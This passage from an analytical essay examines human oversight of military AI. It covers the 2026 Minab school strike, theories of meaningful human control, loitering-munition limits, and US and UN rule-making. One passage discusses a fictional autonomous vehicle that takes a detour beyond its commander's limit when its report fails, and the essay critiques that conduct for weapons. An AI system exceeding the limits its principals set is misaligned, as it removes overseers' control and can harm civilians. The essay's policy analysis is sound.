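Keeping 30 people at work around the clock takes 60 people on 12-hour shifts. If each of 1,000 targets in a day needs three reviewers, such as an analyst, a lawyer and an officer, each reviewer has only 14 minutes per target. If one commander has to approve all 1,000 personally, she has at most 86 seconds for each, however many people work below her. She would have to trust their work or approve strikes in batches.

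These calculations show that an army can preserve time for review only if it hires more reviewers as its software produces more targets. They do not show how long anyone spent on a target in Iran. The United States had also chosen many of the targets before the war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports former officials' account that Central Command keeps a target list compiled over decades, which military lawyers examine. The officials said reviewers would look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Thirty people working continuously for 48 hours could spend another 86 minutes on each of 1,000 targets.

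### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that tracks civilian harm, identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

The school was at a Revolutionary Guard compound and had once been part of the base. Satellite images showed that it had since gained new walls and a separate entrance, and it was listed online as a school. But American targeting data still described it as a military building. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to Particle's *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

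In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cited reports that an analyst had raised concerns about the site as early as 2019. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, investigators found two main failures: people missed an analyst's note, and the military's computer systems did not exchange information. If these reports are correct, human review found the mistake, but the finding didn't reach the people who approved the strike.

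Senior commanders may also have had database warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to CNN, they bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

The role of AI is still disputed. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists and study satellite photographs. He argued that AI might have prevented the strike, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. But according to Erfan's newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts. Erfan's headline mentions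 only AI, while the Hindustan Times headline, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026), includes two of the other causes.

Both explanations could be partly right. The record was wrong long before the war, so the AI probably did not create the error. But commanders who expected software to catch such errors may have assigned fewer people to look for them. No public document shows what Maven or Claude did with the record on the school, so it isn't possible to say how much either contributed.

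The Pentagon has released very little about the strike. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base, Airwars reports. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. On July 13, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon publish its findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published them by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

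American forces made similar mistakes before they had Maven's current tools. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Minab is therefore poor evidence that people would have chosen correctly without AI, but it does suggest that human approval can fail even when the target is a building the army has had years to check.

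### What an approver needs to catch a mistake

Accidents give a biased picture of human review. Investigators write a report when a crew wrongly fires at a friendly aircraft, but the public seldom hears about it when a crew holds fire and the aircraft lands safely. The cases above therefore show how review fails, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it fails.

Human review is likely to catch some errors. In the West Point experiment, the cadets followed the AI into a mistake in fewer than one in ten of the rounds where it was wrong. Human analysts may also be better than the software at recognising objects. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then.

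Even with those old figures, the software and the analyst could work well together if the analyst judged each object independently. Suppose they examine 100 objects and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will identify about 50 correctly, exactly one of them will be right on about 43, and both will be wrong on about six. If the army holds fire whenever they disagree, it will misidentify at most about six of the 100 and will have to look again at 43 or more. But if the analyst accepts whatever the software proposes, 40 of the identifications will be wrong.

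The benefit of human approval depends on the person having information that the machine has not already filtered, as in Talbert's exercise. The Patriot crew had only a symbol and an unanswered radio query. At Minab, comparing a current photograph with an older one might have revealed the error, but another hour with the outdated record would not have helped.

Time helps an approver who has something to check. The cadets needed only a few seconds because they knew which features to look for and could see them in the picture. Checking whether a building has become a school takes longer, since someone has to find recent images, compare them with old ones and perhaps search the internet. An army that gives every target the same 86 seconds will waste time on easy cases and rush difficult ones.

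Training can help or do harm. The West Point results suggest that officers can learn to trust advice according to how well the adviser has been tested. But Patriot crews had learned to trust the system and fire early, which worked against them when the system was wrong. People also make significantly more automation bias errors with software that is consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varies, according to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues. Officers who have seen 500 correct recommendations have little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, so they may need regular practice with errors that instructors have planted.

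An approver also needs to be free to refuse. If commanders reward officers for approving more targets, or bypass warnings to keep a campaign on schedule, they will treat an officer who wants more time as an obstacle. But a Patriot crew that waits may die, and a unit that rejects too many real threats will lose soldiers. A crew can also be wrong to overrule a machine, as the USS Vincennes disaster showed.

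Armies could test whether their approvers make a difference by mixing false targets into realistic exercises and recording how many false and genuine targets each person rejects. An officer who approves 98 of 100 false targets adds almost nothing to the software, however long she looks at each one. If another officer rejects 80 of them and still approves most of the genuine targets, removing her would make the army's attacks considerably less accurate.

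## How meaningful human control is matched to delegated functions

People control an attack by approving its target, but also by deciding what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and by testing the weapon and training its users before launch. Which of these controls matters most depends on which functions the military has delegated to the weapon. A drone pilot who leaves the last kilometre to terminal guidance still has to choose the target and judge what else the drone might hit on the way. An officer who lets software rank targets needs to know how it ranks them and what it has left out. If a weapon finds its own targets, its user has to judge in advance every attack it could make.

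If armies delegate one function at a time, a rule has to specify which judgments people must still make, who must make them, and when, whereas people who expect machines to take over the whole decision can simply choose between banning the weapons and accepting them. A rule for partial delegation is usually called "meaningful human control." It requires people to keep enough understanding of an attack, and enough influence over it, to be responsible for it. Its supporters disagree about how much is enough.

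### Information, action and accountability

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by the UK campaign group Article 36. In March 2013 a British minister had promised that weapons "will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described going from an unmanned aircraft that reports possible targets to one that fires based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this could be "entirely legal". Article 36 pointed out that people always set some of the terms of a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control might not rule anything out. It therefore asked for "meaningful" control and listed three requirements.

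They are easiest to see in the strike on the pickup truck, if the drone has terminal guidance:

- **Information.** The pilot and the planners must know why they think the truck carries soldiers, what surrounds it, what the mission is for, and what the explosion will do there.
- **Action.** A person must do something to start the attack. Locking the drone onto the truck would count.
- **Accountability.** The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must answer for the result.

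Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over each individual attack. One attack may hit several objects, such as the trucks in a column, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon makes several attacks that each need a fresh look at the target and its surroundings. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, noticed that others soon dropped the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. This matters because a commander who can switch a weapon off may still know nothing about what it is attacking.

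### The person who presses a button when a light comes on

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Horowitz and Scharre started from weapons that armed forces already used. They thought states would reject any definition of meaningful human control that ruled out uncontroversial weapons, and that such a definition would also miss what was new about autonomy.

If a person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, a human has fired each shot but has no meaningful control over the weapon. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range combines sensor data with knowledge of the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation, and judges whether this particular shot is lawful. The pilot therefore has meaningful control, even though computers supply everything the pilot knows about the target, the pilot has only seconds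 to decide, and another computer steers the missile.

Horowitz and Scharre derived three components of meaningful human control from such cases. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its users, so that people can control it effectively.

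The drone pilot meets the first component by recognising the truck and deciding to hit it, but not by locking onto whatever the software highlights. Under the second, the pilot may rely on an intelligence officer's identification of the truck, as long as that officer is accountable for it. The third requires that someone has tested whether the guidance stays on the right vehicle in traffic and told the pilot the result.

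This standard is practical, but it depends heavily on the word "enough". Horowitz and Scharre tie it to the law, so people who disagree about what the law requires will also disagree about how much a pilot has to know. They also leave open whether meaningful control is a new legal duty or just a way of keeping the existing rules. If it is a new duty, a weapon could meet every existing rule and still be illegal.

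### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. They treat the weapon and its users as a single decision-making system, and argue that this system must satisfy two conditions, tracking and tracing, for humans to have meaningful control.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, the system would detect children at the target if, and only if, they were there, and their presence would change its behavior. Tracking therefore depends on what the system would do in other circumstances as well as on what it did.

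Suppose the soldiers get out of the truck after the pilot has locked on, and a family gets in. Guidance software that follows the truck's shape will still hit it. The pilot and the drone together may satisfy the condition while the radio link works, because the pilot can turn the drone away, but they no longer do once the link fails. The army could reduce the problem by forbidding pilots to lock on from far away, which would leave less time for the situation to change.

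A system can also give correct answers for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite software that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. A drone that recognised army trucks by the mud around them would have the same fault, however well it did in tests on muddy ground.

**Tracing** means that an outcome leads back to at least one designer or user of the system who understood it properly and can bear moral responsibility for the outcome. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because they earlier chose to drink and drive. Similarly, a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will allow the right action in an emergency. If its engineers made that check impossible, responsibility may lead back to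 them.

Suppose the drone's software switches targets from the truck to a similar van driving past it. The pilot is responsible if they knew this could happen on a busy road, and the manufacturer is responsible if it knew and didn't disclose it. If nobody understood the software well enough to expect the mistake, the condition is not met, even if several officers approved the strike. The short training required for such guidance may not teach soldiers when the guidance fails.

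Neither condition requires a person to act shortly before the explosion. A drone that reliably turned away from children would satisfy the tracking condition better than one that could not, so a more autonomous weapon could be under more meaningful human control. Article 36 would probably disagree, since it wants a person to consider each attack.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a system under meaningful control may still serve a bad purpose. If a commander orders an attack on a school and the drone carries it out exactly as intended, the commander was fully in control.

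### A default of high control, with agreed exceptions

The theories so far apply one standard to every weapon. The Italian lawyer Daniele Amoroso and philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini think no uniform rule can work. A Dutch proposal would have accepted human control at the planning stage, which they consider too permissive for a weapon that then searches for hours among civilians. Forbidding all autonomy would rule out systems such as the Phalanx and Iron Dome, which few people object to when they shoot down missiles and shells.

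One proposal for matching human control to delegated functions reserves three roles for people in every arrangement. People must be able to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians. Someone must be criminally liable if an attack breaks the law. And a moral agent, not a machine, must make decisions about people's lives.

The control these tasks require depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A weapon that defends a base against shells needs less control than one that hunts people, and a weapon used in an empty sea needs less than one used in a town. Weapons that loiter, learn or swarm need more control because they are harder to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini would express this in "if-then" rules. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and works in a well-structured setting, then a supervisor with a veto is enough.

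Their five levels of control, adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, run from the most human control to the least:

| Who does what | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
| Software selects a target and a person must approve it | By agreed exception, such as for targets that planners have already chosen, or in deserts and seas without civilians |
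| Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | By agreed exception, for purely defensive weapons that fire at objects |
| Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere, unless the area and time are so tight that the choice of target reliably leads back to a person |

The top two rows are the default. States would have to agree on each exception, so that no army could exempt its own weapons.

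Amoroso and Tamburrini would not exempt the British Brimstone missile when it searches for targets inside an area its user has marked. An early version could only work this way. The original did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force ordered a modification that let crews select the target with a laser, which implies that it considered marking an area too little control for that war.

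This scheme suits delegation by function better than a single formula does, but its default gives humans less control than it appears to. Software that shows an officer only 20 of 1,000 vehicles, as in the earlier example, would still count as high control. Amoroso and Tamburrini want software to explain its suggestions and training to cover its limits, but an explanation of those 20 vehicles may not reveal what the software left out.

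### Control spread over the targeting cycle

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studies military targeting, argues that we should look for human control in the decisions made before an attack rather than at the moment of firing. In an ordinary air campaign, the pilot may have no part in choosing the target because analysts, lawyers and commanders have already chosen it, each controlling a different part of the result. Drawing on her work, Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that targeting can involve hundreds of people over months.

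Schraagen distinguishes "mission autonomy", which covers what a weapon should do and within which constraints, from "platform autonomy", the weapon's ability to select and engage targets within those constraints. He argues that people hold mission autonomy and so keep platform autonomy within bounds. In his view, a loitering munition differs from a guided missile only in degree, because people programmed both.

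A weapon's last few seconds are a poor guide to who controlled the attack. But a person chooses the specific object that a guided missile hits, whereas the user of a loitering munition chooses only a type of object, and that difference matters to anyone near the target. Sharing control among many people also works only if they pass on what they know, which reportedly did not happen before the Minab strike.

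In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose dropping the word "control". They think it suggests constant supervision, which is slow, needs a link that an enemy can jam, and defeats the purpose of building an autonomous machine. They would rather direct autonomous weapons the way many Western armies already direct junior officers. A commander states the purpose of a mission, the result they want and the risks they will accept, and the subordinate works out how to achieve it. The philosopher Kate Devitt used the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a slightly different approach, in which people write directives for a weapon in advance, much as patients do for their medical care.

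Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional robot vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks it to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves this afterwards.

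They treat this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is, but in a weapon the same behaviour would be alarming. A munition that left its permitted area because it could not contact its commander might serve the mission's purpose and still hit a village the limit was meant to protect. An army that adopts this idea would have to distinguish the limits a machine may exceed from those it may never exceed.

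Command over people also depends on mutual trust and the threat of punishment. Hepworth and colleagues accept that this trust does not extend to machines, and they seek accountability from the military unit as a whole. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject that solution because they think courts must punish individuals for international crimes.

### A loitering munition with three limits

Suppose an army sends a loitering munition against air-defence radars. For 30 minutes, it may attack only objects that transmit on certain frequencies within a circle of 5 square kilometres, about 2.5 km across. Before launch, staff study recent images of the whole area and move the boundary to exclude a clinic. The user does not know which radar the munition will hit, but can consider whether a strike would be acceptable everywhere a radar could be during those 30 minutes.

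Suppose the targets are trucks instead of radars, and 40 trucks cross the area in those 30 minutes, six of them carrying soldiers. The munition can recognise a truck, but probably not what it is carrying, so the user can no longer judge whether the target is lawful. Shrinking the area restores that judgement only if staff can establish that every truck inside is military.

If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each square kilometre, expanding the munition's search area from 5 to 500 square kilometres increases the checking time from 50 minutes to more than 83 hours. By then the first images are out of date. The user still knows that enemy radars are lawful targets, but can no longer judge who will be near the one the munition finds, or whether the harm to them would be excessive.

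If the time increases from 30 minutes to nine hours, the user can no longer judge whether the attack is still justified when it happens. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any half hour that something makes a strike wrong, such as the radar's crew parking beside a block of flats or friendly troops capturing the radar. Over nine hours, the chance that this happens at least once rises to about 30 per cent.

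The limits also interact, so enlarging both the area and the time in this way gives the munition 1,800 times as many square-kilometre-hours in which to encounter something unforeseen. But nine hours over empty ocean may be safer than ten minutes over a town, so no single number for area or time could serve as a general rule.

Even a full set of limits on a weapon's targets can leave some dangers uncontrolled. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting described a ground robot with strict limits on what it could attack but complete freedom to choose its route. Such a robot might cause damage by driving through a village on the way.

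CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work, describes a weapon that the Pentagon tested successfully but never fielded. American engineers developed the LOCAAS after the 1991 Gulf War to find hidden missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search about 160 square kilometres for anything that matched its library of targets. Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew. A data link could have let people intervene, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something else to attack.

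The theories disagree even about the original munition, which has tight limits. It would probably satisfy Horowitz and Scharre if the army had tested it and trained the user. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, much depends on the staff who checked the area, because the munition responds to radar signals, not to people nearby. Amoroso and Tamburrini would put it at their lowest level of control and count its loitering against it. They might accept it if the limits were tight enough, but they give no figures for those limits.

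### Is control before launch enough?

The main objection to such limits is that a person who sets them and then walks away has very little control. Article 36 considered it clearly insufficient for people to merely set some of a mission's terms. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, went further and asked that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", be able to react to unexpected changes, and have a way to suspend the attack quickly.

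Horowitz and Scharre reply that war has rarely worked that way. Commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult, and they could not recall a stone once it was launched. Gunners fire shells at places they cannot see, and many missiles cannot be redirected or aborted after launch. The ability to do either in flight is recent.

Writing for CNAS, Work makes the same case using the example of an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition finds and attacks a vehicle by itself within seconds. If a person had to approve every attack, the bomb would need 40 operators. Work fears that such a rule would push commanders back to unguided weapons, which kill more civilians. Half the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from their targets. Work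 concludes that human judgement is sufficient if the weapon's choice of target follows directly from a deliberate human decision to make a lawful attack.

This reply refutes the demand for a veto over every weapon in flight, but it is a weaker defence of weapons that search for targets. A gunner chooses where a shell will land and roughly when. The skeets search an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, where someone has already located a group of targets. The munition in the example searches an area about 70 times larger, for half an hour instead of a few seconds. Neither the gunner nor the munition's user can call the weapon back, but the munition's user knows much less about what it will hit.

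Long use of a weapon also does not show that control before launch was good enough. People who lay anti-personnel mines exercise all their control beforehand. Most states have joined a treaty banning those mines, largely because they keep killing civilians long after the fighting ends. The Pentagon's decision about the LOCAAS also suggests that officials who accept control before launch in principle do not accept it for every area and duration.

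A better test is whether users can assess every possible strike before they activate a weapon, as the Red Cross demands. A shell fired at a known artillery position can pass, as can a C-RAM that stops incoming rounds. The radar-hunting munition may pass if its operators have checked the area properly. A munition that searches for trucks for nine hours near a town fails, because its user would be approving attacks on trucks that nobody has seen.

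If a weapon fails the test, a radio link could give a person a second chance to judge, but armies often want such weapons because they expect jamming, which can block that link.

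## How governments write human judgement into their rules

Governments usually write short phrases into their rules that require some amount of human judgement, rather than theories of control. Officials then decide how much judgement a particular weapon needs. The table compares phrases collected by The Cove, an Australian Army website, with the American wording and the wording of a draft under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States have discussed autonomous weapons under this UN treaty since 2013.

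| Who uses it | Wording |
|---|---|
| United States | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| United Kingdom | "appropriate human oversight", and elsewhere "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
| CCW draft text | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
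| 42 states, in a joint statement of September 2025 | "meaningful human control" |

The word "appropriate" suits governments that expect machines to take over some functions but not others, because it allows the human judgement required to vary by function. It also lets each government decide for itself whether it has met the requirement.

### The American standard

Since the first version of its directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the Pentagon has required designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security explains that this requires the people who authorise and operate a weapon to follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine, but does not require an operator to control it constantly.

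The directive does not define "appropriate", and American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgement changes with the setting. In a 2018 paper submitted to the CCW talks, the United States argued that the right level can differ even between functions of a single weapon, because computers do some things better than people and people should do others. The forecast that delegation will vary by function has therefore been part of official American reasoning for years.

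The directive's main tool is a review in which senior civilian officials and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before troops receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx, that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

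In the pickup truck strike, a drone would not need the special review if its pilot marks the truck and lets software steer it for the last kilometre. A munition that searches for army trucks by itself would need approval twice. The directive does not define how many civilian trucks may be in the search area before the user's judgement stops being adequate, so the reviewers have to decide, and they seldom publish their reasons.

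The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to report such waivers to Congress. President Trump signed the act on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The Institute for Law & AI lists the waiver policy among the act's most important provisions for overseeing AI.

Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Supporters could reply that a review requires a senior official to ask hard questions about each weapon. That is a real safeguard, though it depends on who holds those posts and how rushed they are.

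### What changed in 2026

On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". Liang reports that under it, the department must require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The dispute with Anthropic was over the same demand. If suppliers cannot limit autonomous weapons by contract, the limits have to come from the law or from the Pentagon's own policy. The directive is policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

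Trump's memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11, ordered such a rewrite within 90 days. Senator Ruben Gallego objected a week later in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's aim of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked whether anyone had analysed how the changes would affect American troops. He worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting its own side or local civilians, so that the host country would expel American forces. That risk is a reason for careful testing, whatever one's view of machines and moral judgement.

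The Pentagon had apparently not published a revision by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text still seems to apply. Nobody outside the government can say whether the new version will keep the phrase about human judgement.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, was not very worried about the revision. He said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the military to put reliability first. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid weapons that malfunction, but weaker reasons to avoid ones that work as intended while leaving nobody to weigh the harm to civilians.

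A Pentagon official told the same outlet that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong in the usual sense of "in the loop", because the directive sets out how to approve weapons that need no operator once activated. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon.

In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) described an October report by a congressional watchdog on weapons and other projects that use AI. Officials said the projects, which included software for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage, did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines.

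Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 as part of the Pentagon's reorganisation around drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

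The command's mission is mostly about supply, although its name suggests that the Pentagon expects machines to take over the fighting. The memo describes building large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive equipment with inexpensive drones. A person can fly an uncrewed drone remotely, so this plan doesn't determine who will choose the targets. It may still influence who does, because an army that buys drones faster than it trains pilots will want each pilot to supervise more of them.

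### What Congress would add

The draft defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would put parts of the directive into law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), this was the committee's first attempt to regulate the subject. The draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced. Their bill's list of purposes begins with a policy "on maximizing autonomy", so the bill does not try to keep machines out of war.

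The draft would forbid the military from using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require commanders and operators to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Responsibility differs from judgment, because an officer can be responsible for a strike she approved without reading the file, and a court could punish her for not reading it.

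Liang describes several requirements meant to give the phrase some content:

- Operators can supervise the weapon, and can intervene or end its operation.
- If something fails, a person can take manual control.
- The people in charge receive enough data to monitor what the weapon is doing.
- The weapon keeps records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

Stored records could make a large practical difference. They might have settled the argument over the Kargu-2 in Libya, and they would help courts and accident investigators even when nobody could have intervened at the time.

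The supervision requirements are harder to apply to a drone whose radio link has failed. A bill before the U.S. Congress with a similar list avoids this problem by requiring such features only "to the maximum extent practicable", and supervision only "when appropriate given system design". Under that wording, a drone built without an antenna might comply because its design does not allow supervision.

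NOTUS points out that the Senate text does not explain what the required judgement would involve. The list mostly describes features of the machine. A weapon could have an off switch, a data feed and excellent records while its operator did not know which of 40 trucks carried soldiers. To exclude that case, a law would have to state what the operator must know before activating the weapon.

The draft is stricter about nuclear weapons and bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, but the draft would not. A rule about the final decision can therefore miss the functions that lead up to it. If software drew up the list of targets and a president had ten minutes to approve an attack on them, a human would have made the decision the draft protects, but software would have done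 much of the work leading up to it.

The House bill is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it reaches further by making the department write guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. These include systems that develop targets and match weapons to them. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change", because the directive concentrates on weapons, while planners in the Iran war had used AI to help decide what to attack.

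This is the part of American law-making that most seriously addresses Davidovic's and Bode's worry that human decisions may be merely formal. The same subcommittee's draft, published by the House Armed Services Committee, also contains a framework for rapidly deploying AI models, so the guidelines would have to be followed despite pressure for speed.

On July 14, the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favour of opening debate, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its bill on July 22. On December 8, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both versions. Only the June requirements that the negotiators kept will bind the Pentagon, and only if the president signs the bill. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military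 AI* that even the original Senate draft had "important gaps" in protecting civilians.

### What the Geneva talks have agreed

The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. A group of government experts has met under it since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons, and the group's chair has turned the discussion into a draft known as the "rolling text". Roughly, the draft covers weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening in those tasks.

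The draft's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is a compromise. The United States prefers "judgement", which a commander can exercise before launch and without a radio link. Many other states want "control", which suggests that a person can influence what the weapon does. "Context-appropriate" allows the balance between the two to vary, so that it can be different for a gun that defends a ship than for a munition that searches a town.

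The phrase "human judgement" would mean little by itself, but a 2023 consensus report by experts listed some of what it might involve, including limits on the types of target a weapon can engage and on the duration, area and scale of its operation, as well as training for its operators. The report was not binding, but the United States, Russia and China all allowed it to be adopted, which suggests that governments can agree on limits to particular functions even when they disagree about a treaty.

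The experts completed their latest report in September 2026, and the CCW's Review Conference took up the question in November. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, published in June, the ICRC had urged states to use the conference to start negotiating a new protocol, a binding addition to the treaty.

On November 21, states gave experts two years to draw up international rules on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether those rules will be legally binding, according to the Science Diplomat's article *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

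Both descriptions are fair. The decision goes further than another round of discussion because it gives the experts a drafting task and a deadline. But a government that dislikes the result can still insist on a voluntary declaration or refuse to adopt anything.

The main groups of states want different things:

| State or group | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary rules based on human judgement. Before the November decision, it proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement |
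| Russia | Has resisted binding rules and argues that existing law is sufficient |
| China | Has said it would support a ban on using some of these weapons, but defines them very narrowly |
| France, Germany and several other European states | Proposed in 2022 to ban weapons operating completely outside human control and to regulate the rest |
| States seeking a treaty, such as Austria, Brazil and Mexico | Want binding prohibitions and restrictions, usually with meaningful human control as the standard |

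The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement that most others want. In November 2025, more than 150 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, while the United States and Russia voted against it. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would set their own terms, but the states whose armies use the most autonomy probably wouldn't join.

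### What the Red Cross would ban and limit

The ICRC wants states to prohibit only two kinds of autonomous weapons: those that target people directly, and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, which may include some whose software keeps learning after launch.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes restrictions on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. Its 2021 position was more specific. It would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, allow use only where there are no civilians, and require that a person can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

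The Phalanx fits these limits well, because it shoots at missiles near a ship and its crew can turn it off. The Harpy attacks a suitable kind of object but may search for too long. A munition that searches for trucks would probably not meet the limits, since trucks are not military by nature. The South Korean sentry gun would be banned if it fired at people without an operator's approval.

The ban on targeting people is the part most open to dispute. Heller would object that autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. The ICRC defends the ban partly on legal grounds, because a soldier may surrender at any moment, and partly on ethical grounds. Better software would weaken only the legal argument.

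The ICRC points to a precedent from 1995, when states banned blinding laser weapons under the CCW before their use became widespread. The case shows that armies will sometimes give up a weapon they do not yet depend on. But a blinding laser has one easily described purpose, whereas autonomy is spread across many weapons that armies already own. The ICRC opens its paper by saying that autonomous weapons are "here – and spreading fast", so it may be too late for a purely preventive ban. The ICRC's combination of bans and restrictions suits that situation better than a simple prohibition would.

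### Which weapons a definition reaches

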